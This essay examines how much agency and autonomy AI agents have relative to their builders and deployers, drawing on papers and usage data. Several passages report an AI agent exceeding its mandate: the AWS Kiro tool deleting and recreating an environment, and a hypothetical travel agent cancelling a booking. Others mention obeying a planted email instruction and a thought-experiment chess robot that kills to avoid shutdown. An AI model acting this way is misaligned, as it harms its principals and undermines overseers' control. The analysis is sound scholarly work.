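# How much agency AI systems have relative to the humans who build and deploy them

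## What do "agency" and "autonomy" mean when said of an AI system?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking account. Firms use agents to write code, run experiments, answer customers and make purchases. People disagree about how much of the result to attribute to the agent and how much to the people who built it, set its task and gave it access, and they sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

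In December 2025 a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing a Financial Times story, reports that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Attribution, the act of treating someone or something as the cause of an action, also shifted in Amazon's internal documents. Fortune (2026) reported that they first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference to AI was gone before the meeting on the subject.

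### From model to AI agent

The core of an AI agent is a trained model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls the basic form of this model a stateless inference engine, because it retains no information between calls and runs only when called. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, has already shaped it by choosing the training data and the behaviour to reward.

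The AI system then receives a written instruction, the prompt, which several people usually help write. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Each item in it has a role, and the roles in descending order of weight are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server controls the system message. Codex also comes with instructions for each model, which whoever installs it can replace. Another message describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. The user's standing preferences and a note on the working folder follow, and the task itself comes last. In Bolin's example the task is "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", and other people wrote most of the text before it.

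A program known as the harness calls the model in a loop. The model's output is either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for building on its Claude models, follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through four turns. Claude first runs the tests and gets three failures, then opens two files, then edits one and runs the tests again, and finally reports that all the tests pass. The user specified the result, and the model's output determined which files to open and what to change. For now, saying that a model "chooses" means only that its output determines such steps. Whether this amounts to agency in any fuller sense is disputed.

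Without tools, a model can only produce text. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to work, decides which tools to connect and therefore which files, accounts and machines the AI agent can access.

In the simplest case, an AI agent's memory is its growing prompt. Codex sends the whole conversation back to the model with each call, including earlier tool results. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. So the engineers who design the harness also shape what information the agent has late in a long job.

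Permissions determine which of the model's requested actions are carried out. Anthropic tells deployers that Claude picks the tools to call, "but you control whether those calls are allowed to execute". A deployer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. If a call is refused, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. These controls can have gaps that a deployer might miss. For example, the sandbox in Codex, which limits access to files and the network, covers only the built-in command-line tool, so external tools must enforce their own limits.

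Ferreira (2026) observes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that most current AI agents start when a request, an event or a schedule triggers them. A person normally chose that trigger. The loop then runs until the model produces a message with no tool call. Deployers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but in Anthropic's kit both settings default to "No limit". Unless the deployer changes them, the model's output determines when the work ends.

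Few of these choices look like decisions about authority at the time. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that development teams bury them in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. They argue that a team should decide openly what it delegates, under what authority and oversight, and how control returns to people. If the team hasn't done this, someone looking for the human decision behind a system's action may find a default setting that nobody remembers accepting.

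Foster distinguishes AI agents from other automated systems by when their course of action is determined. An ordinary automated controller applies a rule that an engineer wrote in advance for what to do if the system departs from the desired state. An AI agent receives a goal and generates the steps while it runs, in combinations that nobody may have foreseen. The difference is one of degree, since adjustable rules and planning software fall between fixed procedures and open-ended generation, and even the most open-ended agent is limited by its tools, permissions and computing budget. But it affects how humans can direct these systems. An engineer can inspect a fixed rule before anyone uses it, whereas an AI agent's plan does not exist until the agent runs, so the engineer can only test the system that will produce it.

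### Agency, autonomy and the gap between them

Agency, broadly, is the capacity to form or pursue a goal through one's own actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the capacity to formulate an intention and carry it out, with "intention" meaning any impetus for action so that the word can cover software. Philosophers have usually required more. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that, on the common view, agency involves acting for reasons, based on beliefs and desires, and that nobody has shown that AI agents have such states.

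Engineers often use "agency" in a weaker sense. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) measures agency by what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest of its five levels, a model only reasons over text it is given. The higher levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and finally changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings. On this scale, a firm can raise an AI agent's agency by giving it a password. The scale is a usable measure of a system's reach, but a high score is not evidence that the system has aims of its own.

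Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. Feng and colleagues instead write "without user involvement", and their "user" can be another AI agent. By their definition, a program that constantly consults a second program has low autonomy even if no person is involved.

An AI system can have a great deal of autonomy but little agency, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues imagine the first case, an AI agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. Safin and Balta describe the second, a system that can update official records or send formal notices but does so only when a human operator triggers each step. They also warn against treating a person's approval as a safety net for the action itself, since approving a payment does not change whether it can be undone.

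Safin and Balta argue that agency and autonomy are linked in practice. The less often people check an AI agent's work, they say, the less it should be able to do, because people have fewer chances to correct it. This is advice to designers, and the two terms still have separate definitions.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. To show this, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

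| Level and user's role | What the AI agent does | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the work | Full control; the AI agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares out the tasks with the user | Edits the plan and can take over any task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, asking the user for preferences and direction | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
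| 4. Approver | Chooses sources, data and methods; turns to the user only for passwords, sign-offs or obstacles it cannot get past | Says in advance which actions need approval, then approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Plans, researches, analyses and writes the whole report, working round any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

A very capable model can operate at level 1, and a weak model can operate at level 5 on a narrow task. If that is right, "the AI acted autonomously" partly describes a choice made by the product team, which could have built the same system to stop and ask.

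Mitchell and colleagues instead classify systems by who controls which parts of the program. In a simple tool-calling system, people decide what the program does and the model decides how. In a multi-step AI agent, people decide only which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and their table lists the system as in control. Their text reserves "fully autonomous" for code that goes beyond predefined constraints, but the table omits that condition. By the table's wording, a coding agent that waits for a person's consent before every command would be at the highest level, while Feng and colleagues would put it near the bottom of their scale.

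*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) had already objected to ladders of this kind, listing "levels of autonomy" among its myths. It cites a US Defense Science Board task force that had urged the Pentagon to give up debating such levels, because a mission consists of many functions running at once, and people and machines may divide the work differently for each. The same is true of present-day AI agents. One of Anthropic's permission modes approves file edits automatically but leaves most other commands to the ordinary rules, so a single session can run at two of Feng and colleagues' levels within a minute. The levels can still describe one kind of action in one set-up, but a single level for a whole product obscures the differences between actions.

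Instead of the ladder, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two everyday meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call that under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is leaving a machine free in a situation it can't handle.

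Given this distinction, there is a problem with how Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy. Evaluators would run an AI agent on a set of tasks without help, then let a person help a little more in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. The least help it needed would determine its level. But this tests self-sufficiency. A system that could finish alone would get level 5 even if its designers had built it to ask before each step, and the evaluation was supposed to measure that design decision.

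*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign blame, treats self-directedness as the freedom to generate one's own goals and one's own means. Someone who tells an AI agent to fix the failing tests has set the goal and left the means open. Much of what people now call autonomy in AI agents is this freedom to choose the means.

### Authority and the principal

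None of these scales records the AI agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Most AI agents have one. Foster separates capability from authority, because an AI agent that can send an email, spend money or delete a database does not have authority to do so for every purpose. Authority is a relation between the AI agent and its principal, so an engineer will not find it by examining the software.

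Ferreira defines autonomy by this relation alone. A principal who sets an AI agent to work gives it a mandate, a record of what it may do on the principal's behalf, which the principal can revoke. An AI agent is "delegated" if such a mandate is in force and autonomous if there is none. It doesn't matter where the agent's goals came from or who owns it. Someone may own an AI agent, pay for its servers and be able to switch it off, yet have no authority over what it pursues.

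These classifications differ greatly from ordinary usage. On this view, a self-driving car is a delegated system if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. So is a coding agent that works all night on a developer's request. Ferreira's example of an autonomous system is a game-playing program that trains against itself. Feng and colleagues' level 5, the "fully autonomous" research assistant, would count as delegated as long as the user could withdraw the request. By this standard, hardly any commercial AI agent is autonomous.

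That is a useful corrective to advertising, but the definition achieves its clarity by treating autonomy as a matter of who has the right to decide, so a principal who is asleep still holds the mandate. Ferreira recognises the problem under another heading, noting that principals see only traces of what an AI agent does and may not detect departures from the mandate. For judging who directs what, retained authority has to mean both a continuing right to change, stop or overrule what the AI agent does and the practical ability to use that right in time.

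### Five questions about any action

"Did the AI do it?" combines several questions that can have different answers: who set the goal, who chose the means, who granted the power to act, who could have stopped it, and who answers for it. The two accounts of the Amazon outage may both be true, because they focus on different questions. The Financial Times story is mainly about the means, the deletion that Kiro reportedly chose. Amazon's reply is about the grant of power, a wrongly configured role that Amazon says could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with manual work. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* addresses who could have stopped it. The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and no compulsory review by a second engineer, a safeguard that Amazon introduced afterwards.

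In a hypothetical case, a firm's finance director instructs an AI agent to cut the firm's travel costs by a tenth this quarter. An IT administrator has connected the agent to the firm's booking account, with permission to change and cancel reservations, and scheduled it to run every night. One night it cancels a refundable hotel room that a saleswoman had booked for a trade fair, though nobody had mentioned that booking to it.

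The finance director set the goal of spending less, but losing the room at the trade fair was not part of that goal. No person set the intermediate goal of cancelling the reservation. Foster lists the questions that such intermediate goals raise, including whether an AI agent may create them at all and which limits they inherit from the original goal. The director answered neither question in the one-sentence instruction.

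The AI agent chose the means. It could have looked for cheaper fares or asked the saleswoman whether she still needed the room. Ferreira proposes a rule: among permitted actions that do the job adequately, take the one with the smallest footprint, counting the changes made, the resources used, the harm to reversibility and the burden left behind. If cheaper fares would have met the target, the cancellation breaks that rule. Nobody at the model's developer had heard of the trade fair, but the developer had a remote part in the cancellation because training shaped what the model tends to do with a vague order.

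The administrator made the AI agent able to cancel rooms, but by Foster's distinction, it does not follow that anyone authorised it to cancel this one. Ferreira suggests that a careful system might translate the instruction "take care of my travel" into standing intentions to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings, and extra weight on punctuality. That ban would not have saved the saleswoman's room, because the AI agent booked nothing. How to classify the mistake also depends on the mandate. If the director's order covered cancellations, Ferreira would call the result "agency loss", the shortfall between what the AI agent did and the best it could have done by the mandate's own standard. If the order did not cover them, the AI agent overstepped its authority, which Ferreira counts separately as a violation, even when it saves money.

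Several people could have stopped it at different times. Weeks earlier, the administrator could have required a person to approve every cancellation. The director could have asked to see a plan. That night, the firm still had the right to intervene but couldn't, because nobody was at work. The saleswoman would have objected at once, but she had no access to the system. By morning, the outcome depended on whether the hotel still had rooms.

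The saleswoman will take her complaint to the firm, which may take it up with the director, the administrator or the company that sold the software. In Ferreira's scheme, the principal is answerable through the mandate. Here the principal is the firm, on whose behalf the director gave the order. Bradshaw and colleagues write that "Only people are held responsible for consequences". How courts and contracts divide that responsibility is a separate question, but the AI agent is not one of the parties who can be held responsible, even though it chose the means.

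Changing one fact in the story tends to change one answer and leave others the same. If the director had written "cancel anything refundable", a human would largely have chosen the means. If a clerk had clicked "approve" on the cancellation at eleven at night, someone could have stopped it, though the idea would still have been the AI agent's. If the AI agent had read an email in which a stranger, hoping to free up a room, had planted an order to cancel, it might have obeyed. Foster warns that AI agents process such text with the same machinery they use for their principal's instructions, and can end up obeying it. The goal would then have come from someone with no authority, though the administrator would still have given the agent the power to carry it out.

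## Do AI systems have agency, or do people ascribe it to them?

The travel-booking AI agent "chose" to cancel a hotel room in the thin sense that its output determined the step. Writers disagree about whether it also acted as a person does. Some hold that an AI system, however complicated, is a tool and that only the people behind it act. Some sociologists and anthropologists think agency is a status that people grant, so nobody could find it by examining a machine or a human being. Others, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, treat agency as a set of functional capacities that a system can have to varying degrees.

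### The case for calling AI a tool

The historian Yuval Harari told a television interviewer that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this an increasingly common mistake. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and that regulates and reflects on its own conduct, and argues that no current machine meets this definition. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaborators must be capable of comparable kinds of intentional action or moral responsibility.

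Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, supplies an argument for the same conclusion. In outline, it has four premises:

1. An agent has intentions of its own and an internal picture of its situation. It decides consciously, could have done something else, and bears responsibility.
2. People outside an AI system set its purposes.
3. The system's outputs follow from design decisions. If ChatGPT's answers vary, that is because its developers built in random parameters.
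4. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its manufacturer or operator adjusts it.

Rehak concludes that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, and that the word "agency" diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. The argument's third premise holds only as long as nobody has built an artificial general intelligence. Rehak doesn't treat surprising behaviour as evidence against it, and attributes the crashes that automated trading caused in 2012 to complex randomness or error rather than intention.

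In the 2026 lecture *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson says an AI "friend" consists of a foundation model derived from human culture, guardrails that a company designed and trained, and a store of memories about one user. The company runs the same model and guardrails for everyone, and only the thin layer of memory differs. Bryson calls the whole arrangement "by no means autonomous" and describes AI as a corporate output.

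But Bryson uses the word "agent" much more loosely than Rehak does. In the lecture, Bryson defines an agent as any vector of change, as in "chemical agent", and a *moral* agent as one that a society considers responsible for its actions. So an AI system can be an agent in the first sense, but Bryson denies that it is autonomous or a moral agent.

The most detailed version of the tool view, Johnson and Verdicchio's *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), predates today's language models. It accuses AI researchers and futurists of "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. It separates the computational artefact, meaning the program and its hardware, from the AI system, which also includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain the artefact and the institutions that give its outputs meaning. For example, a trading program can buy shares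 only because people have connected it to an exchange and treat its output as a bid. Their paper *AI Anxiety* likens stories of AI continuing to run without people to a stock exchange where the bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in money.

They don't deny that machines can run without human intervention, or that the results can surprise people. For example, designers may tell a trading program to buy shares in the best company and to toss a coin if two companies tie. Even the designers may then be unable to predict which shares it will buy, although they chose to have it toss a coin.

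Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that a machine can surprise people only within the limits of its program and hardware. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unexpected route across the floor, but it won't fly. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from other users, but it did not learn to access internet banking.

This last reassurance is weaker now, because AI agents often have general-purpose tools such as a command line or a web browser. Knowing what equipment a machine has therefore no longer narrows down much what it might do. For example, a model with a browser and a saved password can reach internet banking without anyone having programmed that act. Someone did supply the browser and the password, though, so the point about who grants the power to act still holds.

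### Does it matter where the goals came from?

Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an imaginary chess robot that kills to avoid being switched off. They argue that its drive "can always be traced back to the choice of a human designer". This would hold even if another machine had designed the robot, because a person designed that machine or one of its ancestors. Together with Rehak's second premise, this claim gives the most common argument against machine agency, which is that a machine's goals aren't its own.

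An accountant who closes the books on the last day of the month is also pursuing a goal that came from outside. Her employer set it, other people wrote the rules she follows, and a manager corrects her mistakes, yet nobody concludes that she is a tool. She did take the job for reasons of her own, and she could refuse a fraudulent order or resign. But those facts distinguish her from an AI system by her ability to accept, revise or reject a goal, not by where the goal came from.

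A person's reasons for taking a job can also be traced back to her parents, her schooling and the evolution of her species. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) compare training AI agents with raising children. They cite research that children as young as three or four begin to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair. Children get many of their values from their upbringing, and they can then act on those values to oppose the people who raised them.

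A defender of the tool view could argue that developers have power no parent has, because they choose the training objective deliberately and can retrain the model if it turns out wrong. That difference matters a good deal for deciding who is in charge, but it doesn't show that the model lacks agency. If a parent had that much control over a daughter's character, we would think the parent monstrous, but we would still say that the daughter acted.

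The fourth premise has the same weakness. Managers correct employees and parents correct children. Being open to correction shows that someone else has authority, which is compatible with agency.

The third premise depends on how closely an outcome has to "follow from" design. Chai and Railton use the example of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By its developers' account, it played better as they removed human input, and it found entirely new moves. The developers' design decisions explain why it plays chess and why it plays well, but not why it moved a particular bishop on the thirtieth turn, a move they did not choose and probably could not have found.

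The argument then rests mostly on its first premise, that agency requires conscious decision. On that premise, a conscious machine might be an agent even if people assigned its goals, while an unconscious one would not be, even if it developed its own. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current AI agents have conscious experience, though they add that very little is understood about it. So tool theorists who require consciousness may well be right that today's systems lack agency, but the reason would be that the systems lack consciousness rather than that people set their goals.

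Rehak ends by comparing the deployment of AI with organisations' earlier adoption of cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. The dog differs from the other two. Its handler sets the purpose, trains the dog and corrects it, as the premises describe. But the dog searches the luggage hall and picks out the suitcase, which the handler couldn't do, and most people would say that the dog acted, though nobody would hold it responsible for a wrongful arrest. If an AI agent resembles the dog more than the cement, the tool theorists are right that humans are in charge but wrong to infer from this that the system does nothing of its own.

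### Agency as a standing that people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption, shared by Harari and his critics, that agency is something an individual either has or lacks. They draw on sociology and on linguistic anthropology, the study of language in social life. Some languages give the doer of an action a special ending, so that "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" takes a different form from "the boy" in "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markings can give an anthropologist clues to whom and what speakers treat as an agent. Timaite and Castelle similarly want to ask under what conditions people start treating an AI system as an agent.

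The anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people evaluate what someone did, recognise a right to do it, or impose a duty to do it, and may demand reasons in each case. Because accountability consists partly of what other people do, a creature alone on an island couldn't have it, though it might conceivably have flexibility.

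To see how AI researchers have used the word, Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited works, and traced citations back to earlier definitions and forward to later uses. They picked a few definitions as exemplary and assessed six from 1993 to 1997 against the scheme. All six assume control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation of others or any element of accountability, in his case an obligation to return favours. The other five, including the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, define agency purely as a property of the individual.

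The exercise shows that some researchers did think this way, although six hand-picked definitions can't show how common this was. It doesn't show that their concept was incoherent. Timaite and Castelle call it incoherent only "if we take relational accountability as fundamental", and a roboticist in 1995 who wanted a word for machines that steer themselves didn't need to accept that premise.

Timaite and Castelle especially criticize talk of "increasing agency". In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues wrote about harms from "increasingly agentic" systems, and an OpenAI white paper used the noun "agenticness". Timaite and Castelle call such claims nonsensical and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In their view, the number of people who ascribe agency to these systems can increase, but the agency itself cannot.

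If agency means a social standing, this seems right, at least in the sense that nobody can determine that standing from a model's parameters. But half of Timaite and Castelle's own scheme consists of capacities, and capacities can grow. A model that can only write text controls less than the same model with access to a payment system, and Safin and Balta's five levels capture that difference. People who call AI systems "increasingly agentic" usually mean something like this and may be correct. Timaite and Castelle's grid could not show the change because they mark each element only as present or absent.

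Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, also located agency outside the individual mind. Timaite and Castelle report that he counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer, a door closer, a cat and a rug. Under this definition, people can observe whether something acts without having to settle what it intends. But the term no longer distinguishes an AI agent from the rack that holds its servers, since both count as actors. Timaite and Castelle also raise a political objection, taken from the sociologist Monica Casper, that spreading agency so widely can hide the power and accountability of the people involved.

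They close with three questions for anyone who uses AI agents. Would you blame or praise the system for what it did? Would you consider it answerable for its actions, given that a model's explanations of its earlier outputs may have little to do with how it produced them? Would you give it a gift and expect one in return? They take the absurdity of some of these questions as a sign that AI agents don't yet have agency in the full social sense.

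On the relational view, the idea of AI agency would become coherent if people or the law consistently held AI systems to account. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has already granted and revoked a limited licence of this kind for driverless vehicles. The example is doubtful because the company operating the cars, rather than the cars themselves, holds the permit and loses it.

### Can an ascription be mistaken?

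Some AI safety researchers test whether language models deceive or scheme. According to Timaite and Castelle, researchers who tell a model in a prompt that it "wants" to achieve something are treating it as an agent, with instructions to follow and a right to carry them out, before the experiment begins. Timaite and Castelle conclude that language models are agents, but only for these researchers. They also compare the researchers with witch-doctors who used divination to uncover hidden culprits among the Azande, a Central African people.

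These two remarks are hard to reconcile. The comparison with divination implies that the researchers are mistaken, but if a thing is an agent for whoever treats it as one, they have nothing to be mistaken about.

Timaite and Castelle could reply that a social standing is more than a private opinion. Money depends on social agreement, but a shopkeeper who accepts a banknote that the central bank has withdrawn is still wrong about its worth. A few researchers could likewise be wrong about a standing that the wider society hasn't granted. This reply allows for individuals to be wrong, but not for everybody to be wrong at once.

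Yet everybody could be wrong about whether a system has agency. Rehak recounts the case of ELIZA, a chat program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA put words from what the user typed into ready-made questions such as "Do you enjoy being X?", or gave a stock reply such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum was astonished that people inside and outside the profession credited it with empathy and personality. Even if every user had agreed, reading the program would have shown they were wrong, because nothing in it kept track of how anyone felt.

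People also ascribe too little agency to some systems. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that we recognise agents automatically by a few surface cues, such as a body, movement that starts by itself, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. A system that recommends videos shows hardly any of these, since it has no body and does nothing until someone opens the page. But training has shaped all its parts to maximise the time people spend watching, and it adapts its choices to each viewer. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness and internal coherence, low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals, but acknowledges that these are rough estimates. Crook worries that viewers who would be on guard against a pushy salesman aren't on guard against a list of suggested videos, even when the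 list works against their considered aims.

Both kinds of error make sense only if ascriptions of agency are partly claims about what a system can do. A pilot study of humanoid robots described in Bryson's lecture fits with this. People who were given information about how the robot worked understood it better and judged it less autonomous and more under human control. People tend to revise judgements of fact in this way when they learn more, although a pilot study is weak evidence.

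The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to test whether a system has beliefs and goals without looking for a hidden mental ingredient. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but in practice the player asks what an opponent who wanted to win would do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. One treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this strategy works reliably across many situations, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense Dennett thought mattered. Anyone can take the stance towards anything, but it isn't always useful. Saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to gives a correct prediction, but we could already make that prediction without ascribing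 wants to the lectern.

By this test, ELIZA's users were wrong to ascribe empathy to it, because anyone who relied on that empathy would soon have been disappointed. Ascribing a goal works better for an AI agent that someone has asked to fix failing tests. If we assume it is trying to get the tests to pass, we can predict that it will open the relevant files, change something and run the tests again. No one could easily predict this by inspecting billions of parameters. The ascription could still fail in an unfamiliar case, which would be a reason to withdraw or narrow it.

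### Agency as a matter of degree

Dennett's test concerns how well a description predicts a system's behavior, while other philosophers try to specify which capacities a system needs to count as an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria. An agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). All three apply at a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features someone chooses to observe and describe the system by.

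Because of the last clause, the same AI agent can meet the criteria at one level of description and fail them at another. The user of a coding agent that works overnight sees a request in the evening and finished code in the morning. At that level, the agent meets the criteria, because it changed its state many times without prompting and altered its approach as results came in. It fails them at the level of an engineer watching each call to the model, who sees a model that produces output only when the harness calls it, by rules that stay fixed because nobody is retraining it.

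Whether an AI system counts as an agent depends on the level at which someone describes it, but once that level is fixed, the facts determine the answer. There are also good reasons to choose one level over another for a given purpose. A manager deciding what to leave running overnight needs the user's description, while an engineer looking for a fault needs a description of the system's internal workings. Some of the disagreement over whether AI "really" acts is between people who are describing it at different levels and haven't said so.

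Chai and Railton break agency down further, into seven capacities. A system may be able to represent its surroundings and options, have goals and direct resources at them, assign expected values to the options, choose between them, plan and monitor a sequence of steps, learn from the difference between expected and actual results, and do all this with some independence from outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and systems differ in which ones they have and how much. The larva of a sponge can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room and starts itself when dust builds up also has low levels of these capacities. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain is organised to reach a destination.

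Chai and Railton's best answer to the argument from goals is their account of why people want such systems. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to tell it when to turn and brake, so the passenger names the destination and the car works out the rest. Chai and Railton agree with the tool theorists that, for now, people mostly supply the final goals of AI agents, which choose only their sub-goals and plans. They regard this as a fact about current products. Other agents in nature, including people, also revise their final goals.

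Rehak describes nearly the same division of labour. By his account, engineers first called machines "autonomous" when the machines allowed more flexibility in the means than an assembly line does. In all such systems, he writes, people determine the goals and rules before the system "dynamically pursues the given tasks". He would therefore prefer the term "automated driving", and much of this disagreement is about whether the word "autonomous" fits.

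Part of the disagreement over whether AI systems have agency is about how to expect them to behave. If an AI agent is a tool, it should be enough for operators to notice faults and fix them. Chai and Railton doubt that this is enough, because a system that forms its own sub-goals may form one that its operators would have forbidden and act on it before anyone can review it. They want AI agents to have some ability of their own to recognise dangerous situations, just as parents want a child to behave safely when no adult is in the room.

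One difficulty with this view is that it attributes agency to very simple things. Chai and Railton allow that even a motion-sensitive light switch has the most minimal dimension of agency. They can fairly answer that a system's profile across the dimensions matters more than whether we call it an agent. But then "more agency" has no clear meaning until someone names the dimension, since an AI system may be better than a bacterium at planning and worse at keeping itself going. Timaite and Castelle's complaint about "increasing agency" is justified to that extent.

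Chai and Railton also write that AI agents will share with humans "a fundamental concern" with freedom, security and resources, and suggest giving these agents a growing part in decisions that affect them. This is a more serious problem because nothing in the seven capacities supports it. The vacuum cleaner has a goal and would reach it sooner with more electricity, but nobody treats this as a concern that others ought to respect. The capacities justify using goals to predict and explain a system's behaviour, but claiming that the system has interests of its own would need a further argument. Chai and Railton also grant that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and feeling.

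### Whether functional agency brings responsibility

Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate agency from responsibility. In their scheme, an observer sets a threshold on what a system does. The system is morally good if all of its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it, and it needs no free will or mental states to count as either. A program could therefore be a source of evil without being responsible for it. They extend this "mind-less morality" to animals and organisations. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to them, examines questions this leaves open, including whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible.

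Johnson and Verdicchio would say no, because releasing a machine that can do harm is a human act. They discuss the philosopher Andreas Matthias's example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a child. Matthias thought that no one could have foreseen this or could justly be blamed for it. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave a robot the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They are surely right in this case, because designers should expect some flats to have children in them.

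Chai and Railton consider a harder case, in which a driverless car has passed every applicable safety standard and the person on board has taken due care, but the car still makes a decision that causes an accident. They think responsibility lies with the producer or the user in the near term, but that this view becomes harder to defend as the systems become more autonomous. They suggest that the law could hold an AI agent accountable much as it does a corporation, without assuming that the agent has a unified mind or moral feelings. A court might restrict the agent's resources or freedom of action, and the agent could learn from the penalty.

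The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks. A fine works on a company because it costs the owners money, and directors and staff can then change what the company does. For an AI agent, it isn't clear what would bear the penalty. Chai and Railton concede that such a system may run partly in the cloud, involve several AI agents at once, and be continually updated or replaced. Timaite and Castelle add that current models can't learn continually, which makes blaming one inconsequential. In practice, the system's owner would bear the loss, and the people who train it would have to learn from the penalty.

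Bryson sees responsibility as something that the moral agents of a society assign to each other, which presupposes that they are peers. A list of capacities can't establish that an AI system is a peer, and even a long list wouldn't excuse anyone else. A bank clerk has every capacity that Chai and Railton name, along with consciousness and full social standing, but if the clerk sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer still holds the bank responsible.

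## How closely do people direct AI agents in everyday use?

People can be responsible for an AI agent without supervising it closely, just as a bank is responsible for its clerks' transfers whether or not it checks them. The most detailed evidence of how closely people supervise agents comes from AI companies' records of how people use their products. These records mostly concern programmers, and the companies that publish them also sell the systems.

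### How long AI agents work between stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and from its public API, through which thousands of other companies run Claude inside their own software. The researchers can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish and see when the user stepped in, so they can study how people supervise an agent over time, but only in one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API records show what agents do across many businesses, but only as individual tool calls, such as a file edit or an email. The researchers can't reliably join these calls into sessions, so they can't see what led up to an action or what followed it.

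In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so Claude Code was working alone for longer in only a very small share of its use.

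The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the tool, giving it harder tasks, and benefiting from product improvements.

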